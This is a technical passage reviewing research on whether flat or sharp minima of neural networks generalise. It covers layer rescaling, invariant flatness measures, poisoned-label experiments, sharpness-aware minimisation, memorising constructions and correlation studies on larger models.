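The proof constructs a vast number of large networks that compute nearly the same function as the small one. Their combined volume exceeds that of the poorly generalising networks once n is large enough. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly Wε for deep enough networks and enough data, even though the network has to fit the wrong labels. To show that networks that fit the wrong labels in this way exist, Madhow and Wang attach narrow spikes to the small network, one for each wrong label. These spikes resemble the islands that Huang and colleagues saw in the swiss roll.

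The bound is of little use for the classifiers of 2019. For example, a ReLU network shaped like the Iris classifier has one hidden layer of four units. Assuming that two units would be enough, with weights up to 10, inputs up to 8 cm, a tolerance of 0.1 and 120 examples, the full formula gives about 2.3 times a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs, but a bound on a probability rules nothing out unless it is below 1.

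### Classifiers with 35 to 341 weights

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) describes the experiment closest in size to the 2019 networks. Each training set had 40 points in a plane, 20 on each arm of a two-armed spiral. Zhang estimated the average test accuracy over all weight settings with a given training loss, using the same algorithm that Pakman and colleagues used later. Zhang then compared this estimate with the average test accuracy of 100 networks trained to that loss. The table shows the results after 5,000 epochs of training.

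| Hidden layers × units | Weights | Trained networks, % | Average setting with the same loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 6 | 116 | 74 | 85 |
| 4 × 6 | 158 | 75 | 85 |
| 3 × 8 | 186 | 77 | 87 |
| 4 × 8 | 258 | 78 | 87 |

In these networks, training did 9 to 11 points worse than a typical weight setting with the same training loss. This conflicts with the idea that data size explains the difference, since 40 examples is close to the 32 with which Peleg and Hein found the opposite. But 40 points cover a plane far better than 32 images cover the space of possible images, so the amount of data may matter relative to the difficulty of the task. The comparison also gives sampling an advantage, because Zhang sampled only settings with every weight within about ±0.8 (for 6 units) or ±0.7 (for 8) and mentions no such limit for training. Limiting the weights reduces overconfidence, much as weight decay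 does.

Results on the shape of the network are no more consistent. Peleg and Hein found that randomly drawn networks kept the same accuracy as they got wider and did worse as they got deeper. Zhang found that typical solutions with perfect training accuracy did better in deeper networks and worse in wider ones. The proofs in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* agree with Zhang's results, but they cover matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. In the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, wider networks did better. Nobody can yet predict from these larger networks what the typical fitted Iris classifier would be like.

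The volume argument should be weaker for such a small network. Keskar and colleagues found steep walls in about 5% of directions. Suppose a bad basin has a curvature of 100 in 5% of its directions, where an otherwise identical good basin has a curvature of 1. The bad basin is then ten times narrower in those directions. In a network with 269,722 weights, that is about 13,500 directions, so the good basin has 10^13,500 times the volume. In the Iris network, it is two directions and a factor of 100. That still clearly favours the good basin, but 350 walks per setting would include a few exceptions, and bad basins could also outnumber good ones.

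The progressive gradient walks of 2019 did not sample by volume either. Their steps never shrank, so they favoured basins wide enough to contain a step. On Iris, a typical step is about 0.07 long with ε = 0.02 and about 0.7 long with ε = 0.2, so a basin 0.3 across can hold a walk with the smaller steps but not one with the larger steps. This could partly explain why micro walks from the narrow start did worse on held-out data than macro walks in the sigmoid networks, but not why that pattern disappeared with other activation functions.

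Small networks may lack the most extreme bad solutions. Poisoning needs enough spare capacity to fit both the training set and the wrong answers, and the Iris network, with 35 weights for 120 flowers, probably cannot enclose every flower in its own small region. Milder cases can arise without poisoning because ordinary data, such as the Diabetes set, contain similar examples with opposite labels. A network that fits two patients with similar measurements but different diagnoses has to put a steep boundary between them. That would give low-error points with large gradients and poor held-out error, as in some of the 2019 clouds.

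Checking the extreme case on the seven original problems would take little computing. One could split each dataset three ways, train on the first part, poison with the second and measure held-out error on the third. With at most 341 weights, it is also quick to compute the full Hessian at each solution and to estimate basin volumes with the correction that Scherlis and Belrose propose.

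## Sharp solutions that generalise well, and flat ones that do not

Poisoned training leads to solutions that are sharp and generalise poorly, but neither property implies the other. In a ReLU network, one can make any solution that generalises well as sharp as one likes by changing the weights without changing the network's outputs.

### Multiplying one layer and dividing the next

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses the fact that ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying every weight leading into a hidden layer by α and dividing every weight leading out of it by α therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input.

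A single ReLU unit with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its input weight a and output weight b are both positive, so its output for a positive input x is abx. With one training example (x = 1, target 1) and half the squared error as the loss, E_t = ½(ab − 1)². Every setting with ab = 1 fits the example perfectly and has sharpness a² + b². If the output is 1.1 instead of 1, the gradient magnitude is 0.1 × √(a² + b²).

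| a | b for an output of 1 | Sharpness | b for an output of 1.1 | E_t | Gradient magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 10 |

In a loss-gradient cloud, the three settings with an output of 1.1 would be three dots at the same training error but very different heights, although they compute the same function and so have the same held-out error. The height of a dot from a ReLU network therefore depends partly on how the weights are divided between the layers.

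The shift argument still holds here, but only because the shift changes too. Suppose the held-out error is ½(ab − 0.95)², which equals 0.00125 at every perfect fit. The nearest point with ab = 0.95 is about 0.036 away from a = b = 1, but only 0.005 away from a = 10, b = 0.1. The steeper valley has a smaller shift, so ½λΔ² is roughly 0.00125 in both.

Dinh and colleagues prove that the trick works on any minimum of a ReLU network whose Hessian is not zero. With several layers, it can raise most of the non-zero eigenvalues at once, so ignoring a few steep directions does not help. The volume of the low-error region does not work as a measure of flatness either, because it is infinite around every minimum that does not have a layer of zeros. In the example, the settings with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form an endless band along a curve, with infinite area. For the measure that Keskar and colleagues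 used, one can shrink a layer until the permitted moves include setting it to zero, which destroys the classifier. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem when the moves were restricted to a few random directions.

Rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make one. For example, when ab = 1, a² + b² is always at least 2. The argument therefore shows that solutions that generalise well have sharp copies, but not whether solutions that generalise poorly have copies as flat as the flattest good ones.

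The exact rescaling trick also works with leaky ReLU, maxout and linear units, but not with the sigmoid units of the Iris network, because doubling the input to a sigmoid does not double its output. Two weaker versions do work with sigmoids. One relies on a sigmoid being nearly a straight line, ½ + z/4, when its input z is small. For example, halving an input of 0.2, doubling the output weight and correcting the output bias changes a unit's contribution only from 0.5498 to 0.5500. Units that work in this range can be rescaled almost freely, but saturated units cannot.

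The other version is exact and applies to any network. If someone records petal lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres, the same Iris classifier has petal-length weights a tenth as large, and along those weights the slopes are ten times steeper and the curvatures a hundred times higher. Since the other weights keep their curvatures, two solutions can swap places in a ranking by sharpness. Dinh and colleagues make this point for any one-to-one change of coordinates, and conclude that flatness has no meaning until the coordinates are fixed. The 2019 walks on each problem all used the same coordinates, so differences among their dots are real, but the ranking of the dots by gradient depends on the choice of coordinates, which is unrelated to what is being classified.

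### Measures that do not change under rescaling

Researchers who think flatness matters have mostly responded by changing how they measure it. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight example, the curvature along b is a², and multiplying it by b² gives 1 in every row of the table. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops this into relative flatness, the measure that changes with a classifier's confidence.

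Adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. If both weights in the example may grow by 0.1, the error rises to 0.022 in the first row, 0.52 in the second and 50 in the third. If both may grow by 10%, the output becomes 1.21 and the error 0.022 in all three rows. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) give a short proof that adaptive sharpness stays the same under every rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged, including those in networks with normalisation layers and in transformers. They also note that, under cross-entropy, adaptive sharpness still falls towards zero as confidence grows, so they divide the outputs for each example by the standard deviation of those outputs across the classes before computing the loss.

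A measure that passes these tests on paper can fail them in the form that people actually compute. Exact relative flatness is expensive, so researchers have replaced it with an upper bound, which for one example is

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − Σp²)

where W holds the last layer's weights, with one row per class, h is the input to that layer and the p are the predicted probabilities. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, noticed that adding the same numbers to every row of W leaves a softmax classifier's probabilities unchanged but changes ‖W‖². Take three classes with one weight each, 1, 0 and −1, and h = 1. The bound is 0.98 and the exact value is 0.42. If we add 10 to each weight, the probabilities and the exact value stay the same, but the bound rises to 148.

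Subtracting the average row from every row removes the problem and gives the smallest value the bound can take for that classifier. In five image classifiers trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, the original bound was initially only 10% to 12% above the corrected one, so ordinary training does not distort it much. The choice of convention can matter more, since setting one class's row to zero, which is standard in statistics, doubles the bound on average.

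The defect matters when the bound is part of the training objective, as it was in a 2025 study of whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks whose predictions matched but whose bounds differed by a factor of 100. After one training step that included the bound, the predictions differed in every pair. With the corrected bound, they stayed the same almost to numerical precision. These experiments do not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, and Opazo does not claim that they do. The corrected bound is also loose, at over 100 times the exact value in networks trained on modular addition.

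Other researchers had derived a robustness guarantee from the same bound, but they made a separate error by assuming that the gradient at a minimum is zero for each example, when only the average is zero. Suppose three training examples have the same input, and two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel although none is zero. When Opazo changed the input by 1%, the loss on a class 1 example rose by 0.0023, more than 210 times the guaranteed limit. A bound on the change in one example's loss must include the slope for that example as well as the curvature.

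### Solutions found with more data

A larger training set is a more natural source of sharp, accurate solutions than rescaling, because training would rarely reach the sharp copies of a solution that rescaling produces. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained image classifiers on whole datasets and on fractions as small as 0.1%, which for MNIST is 60 images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

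| Network and data | Trained on all images | Trained on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.7 | 67.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 88.2 | 63.9 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 52.8 | 19.7 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.5 | 23.0 |

A network trained on all of MNIST also fits the 60 images, so it is a low-error point in their landscape too. Fan and colleagues compared the width of its basin in that landscape with that of the network trained on only those 60. The network trained on all of MNIST had the smaller basin but reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the other. On all the image datasets, the solution that training found on a given set of images had the largest basin in that set's own landscape, and solutions from larger sets had smaller basins but better accuracy.

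They estimated volumes by the method that Huang and colleagues had used for poisoned solutions, with 500 random directions, a loss threshold of 0.1, and steps scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. The method has three weaknesses, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge:

- It sees only the part of the basin that straight lines from the solution can reach.
- The longest distance determines almost the whole estimate.
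- Rescaling the layers can change the result.

In the two-weight model, the area reachable by straight lines is the same from every starting point along the curve ab = 1, because rescaling stretches one axis exactly as much as it shrinks the other. When the layers differ in size, rescaling can change the reachable volume. In a ReLU network shaped like the Iris classifier, 20 weights lead into the hidden units and 12 lead out of them, so doubling the first group and halving the second multiplies the volume by 2⁸, or 256, without changing any prediction. Scaling the steps by layer is meant to correct for this change.

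The ordering of the basins does not seem to depend on these details. It stayed the same with 50 directions, with a threshold of 0.01, without the scaling by layer, and with a different optimiser. On the 60 MNIST images, the average and the shortest distance to the edge of the basin gave the same ordering as the longest. For the swiss roll, the ordering was less clear, and changing the threshold could reverse it.

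The flattest solution in a landscape is therefore not always the best one in it, but this does not mean that someone with only 60 images should look for sharp solutions. The other 59,940 images moved the 97.7% network close enough to the held-out minimum to make up for its steep walls. Nothing in the landscape of the 60 images distinguishes it from the many sharp solutions that generalise badly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images instead of correct ones, adding even about 3% of the original number made the basins noticeably smaller.

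Within one landscape, flatter solutions still tended to do better. Small batches led to larger basins and higher test accuracy than large batches, in line with Keskar and colleagues. So did sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat regions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the error, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The gains in accuracy were modest, and larger on the swiss roll with little data. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the link between basin volume and accuracy was noisy and varied with the problem and the amount of data. The 2019 walks for a given problem also appear to have shared one training set, so the comparison within one landscape is the relevant one for them.

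Fan and colleagues found a clear exception within one landscape, that of a network trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Between epochs 500 and 5,000 the training error hardly changed, but the basin shrank steadily and test accuracy rose sharply after a long plateau, a pattern known as grokking, so the solution that generalised was the sharper one. Earlier work suggests that the network had replaced memorised answers with a simple algorithm, which needs precise weights.

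### Tight boundaries without mistakes

A correct solution also has to be sharp if the classes lie close together. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested this with 100 points on two concentric circles, one circle per class. They increased the radius of the inner circle from 0 to 0.9 times that of the outer one and trained 100 small networks at each setting, using the same 100 sets of starting weights. Every network classified all training and test points correctly. Sharpness still rose as the gap narrowed, both by relative flatness and by the Fisher–Rao norm, another measure that does not change when layers are rescaled.

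The classifier with one measurement behaves the same way. Its curvature is 84 for two examples that are 0.1 apart, and it depends on the distance between them, not on whether their labels are right.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also gave some of the points random labels. Networks trained on this data needed up to 20,000 epochs instead of 300 and generalised badly. Their relative flatness values, where higher means sharper, were orders of magnitude above any produced by narrowing the gap. Extreme sharpness therefore still indicated poor generalisation here, although moderate sharpness did not.

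However, each gap width is a different problem with its own landscape. The flatness hypothesis is about solutions to the same problem, and in this experiment no flatter network did worse than a sharper one on the same problem. Accuracy was also 100% throughout, so there were no differences in accuracy for sharpness to explain, though held-out cross-entropy could have changed. The experiment does rule out a universal sharpness threshold above which a solution counts as overfitted, since a sharpness of 84 is unavoidable for one dataset but a bad sign for another.

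(The paper also compares the minima of textbook functions such as Himmelblau's, which has four minima with the same value and largest curvatures between 81 and 134. Those are curvatures with respect to the function's inputs, not a network's weights, so they say little about generalisation.)

The larger experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues are harder to answer in this way, because they compare networks on the same data. The team trained three types of image classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with ten sets of starting weights per setting. Each was trained plainly or with weight decay, altered copies of the images or SAM. The regularised networks were often sharper than the plain ones, and also more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. Among the plain networks on CIFAR-10, flatter solutions had smaller generalisation gaps, but there was no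 such relationship among those trained with both altered images and SAM.

The networks' confidence in their predictions probably explains part of this result, as in Granziol's experiments with weight decay. An unregularised network fits its training images more closely than a regularised one, which lowers even the sharpness measures that don't change when weights are rescaled between layers.

### When the flattest solution memorises

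All these cases concern sharp solutions that generalise well. A solution that is as flat as possible but useless on new data is stronger evidence against the idea that flatness is enough. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, constructed such a solution for a version of XOR. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two, so the other d − 2 are irrelevant. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and learn with squared error, and sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian.

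When a network fits every example exactly, the second derivatives of its output drop out, and the trace is

(2/n) × the sum over the n training examples of ‖gradient of the output‖²

For an example with target 1 or −1, the squared gradient of the output is at least 2√(d + 1) if the hidden units have biases. The smallest possible trace is therefore 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30.

Two very different networks reach that minimum. One has four active hidden units, each of which responds to one combination of the first two inputs, and it is right on every possible input. The other has one hidden unit per training example. Every input is a corner of a cube, so a flat boundary can separate it from all the other corners. Each unit's bias places this boundary just inside the unit's own example, so the unit outputs zero for every other input. This network fits the training data but outputs 0 for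 every unseen input. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion inputs. The two networks are equally sharp, so sharpness can't distinguish them.

Without biases, the threshold of each unit has to pass through the origin, so no unit can isolate a single corner and the memorising network is impossible. Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest solutions then generalise, with a held-out error of about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, once n is somewhat larger than d.

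They then trained networks with SAM one example at a time, with d = 30 and n = 100. They also tried simplified forms of batch and layer normalisation. The batch version divides each hidden unit's output by its typical size over the training set, and the layer version divides all the hidden outputs for one example by their combined length.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find one that does? |
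|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for a suitably complete training set | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In a network with biases and no normalisation, SAM reached a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but did much worse on new inputs, and its results deteriorated after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, flat solutions that memorise the training data also exist, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to that solution, but Wen and colleagues do not know what it was.

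The sigmoid classifiers of 2019 have biases, so the proof for networks without biases does not apply to them. But they are far too small to memorise with this construction, which needs one hidden unit per example. The Iris network has 4 hidden units for 120 flowers. Each flower also has only four measurements, so many lie among the others, where no single flat boundary can separate them from the rest.

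### When the flattest solution has to generalise

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, June 2026) proves that flatness does help under certain conditions, despite rescaling. It studies multi-index models, in which the target depends on the inputs only through a few weighted sums of them. XOR is an example with two-valued inputs, since only two of the d inputs matter. The theorem instead assumes independent, normally distributed inputs and as many training examples as inputs.

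The networks have one hidden layer with an activation that turns a factor α in its input into a factor α^c in its output. ReLU and leaky ReLU have c = 1, and squaring has c = 2. Sigmoid and tanh are excluded. For each network that fits the data exactly, Vardhan and colleagues consider all its rescaled copies and take the smallest trace among them. Two results follow:

- Some bad solutions cannot be made flat. If the hidden units look in directions unrelated to those that determine the target, the smallest trace is at least about n^(c/(c+1)) times the lowest that any solution could reach. For ReLU units and 500 examples, this is a factor of roughly 22.
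- Every solution whose smallest trace is within a constant factor of that lowest value generalises, and its held-out error approaches the best possible as n grows.

The second result answers the question that Dinh and colleagues left open, but only under strict conditions. The network needs at least twice as many hidden units as there are examples, and a network of the same type has to be able to reproduce the target almost exactly. The noise in the targets must also be tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 or less, up to a constant, for 500 examples, 1,000 hidden units and targets of size 1. With more noise, the proof breaks down because every exact fit becomes about as sharp as a bad one. Medical data like the Diabetes set, where similar patients have different diagnoses, are far from meeting this condition.

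Vardhan and colleagues argue that the memorising network of Wen and colleagues does not undermine their result, because normally distributed examples are unlikely all to be corners of the shape they span. This is wrong for the number of examples in the theorem, because d random points in d dimensions always form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, and every one of them is a corner. In 100 dimensions, a unit whose weights point towards its own example can have its threshold about 10 standard deviations out, so practically no new input would activate it. The theorem concerns networks without biases, where this construction fails, but the claim that it extends to networks with biases looks doubtful.

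Their experiments also show that flatter fits do not always generalise better. With 100 inputs and 500 examples, they fixed the directions of 5,000 hidden units at various degrees of alignment with the true ones and solved for the flattest exact fit. Flatter fits had lower held-out error with every activation they tried when the target was a sum of five functions in different directions. When the target depended on one direction, this was still true for leaky ReLU and squared units, but the flattest ReLU solution generalised badly. It also did badly on a target too complicated for a two-layer network.

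### Larger models

Studies that compare many trained networks can test whether these theorems describe what happens in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which sharpness and held-out error rise and fall together, from a weak version, in which the flattest networks generalise well but some sharp ones may too. Sharp copies and tight boundaries are evidence against the strong version only, while the memorising network is evidence against both.

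The 2023 study compared only networks with the same architecture and measured their sharpness on the same training images, so differences between landscapes cannot explain its results, though they might explain those for the circles. It used adaptive sharpness, so rescaling cannot explain the results either. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and image alteration, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without the correction for confidence.

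Andriushchenko and colleagues also examined two pretrained models that they had trained further on a new task: CLIP, which matches images to captions, and BERT, a language model. Across their experiments, sharpness mostly followed training settings such as the learning rate. Those settings helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others, so sharper networks generalised better in some cases and worse in others. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on data from a different source, such as altered versions of the ImageNet test set. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) confirmed that flatter CLIP solutions were consistently worse on such data, and found that sharpness measured layer by layer was a better guide. These tests involve a different kind of shift from the Iris example, because the training and test images come from different distributions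 and the gap would remain even with unlimited training data.

Newer measures have done better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure has the strongest rank correlation with the generalisation gap of all those it compares, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on several other tasks. However, the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the study tried various values and plotted the one with the highest correlation. Tuning a measure on the same networks it is meant to explain makes it look better than it would on new ones.

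The comparison by Cheng and colleagues in June 2026 considers complexity as well as sharpness. An earlier study of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks had combined the two in fixed formulas, whose rank correlations with the generalisation gap were only 0.360 and 0.398. Instead of using a formula, Cheng and colleagues take pairs of networks in which one is both flatter and less complex than the other, and count how often that one has the larger gap. If sharpness and complexity together explained generalisation perfectly, this would never happen.

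The study tested sixteen combinations of four sharpness measures, all corrected for the size of the weights, and four complexity measures. The best combinations worked well across many architectures, optimisers and datasets, though some settings remained unexplained. Sharpness measured over larger moves of the weights often worked much better than curvature at a single point, which sometimes failed altogether. The size of the move mattered more than whether sharpness was the average rise in error or the worst. This result is discouraging for a loss-gradient cloud, because the gradient is also measured at a single point.

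The most reliable measure of complexity was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting the average over the classes, which takes the network's confidence into account. In the example with 20 held-out points, the overconfident solutions were flatter but generalised worse, so sharpness alone gave the wrong ranking. They also had larger outputs, which made them more complex by this measure. When one solution is flatter and the other is less complex, the method makes no prediction about which generalises better.
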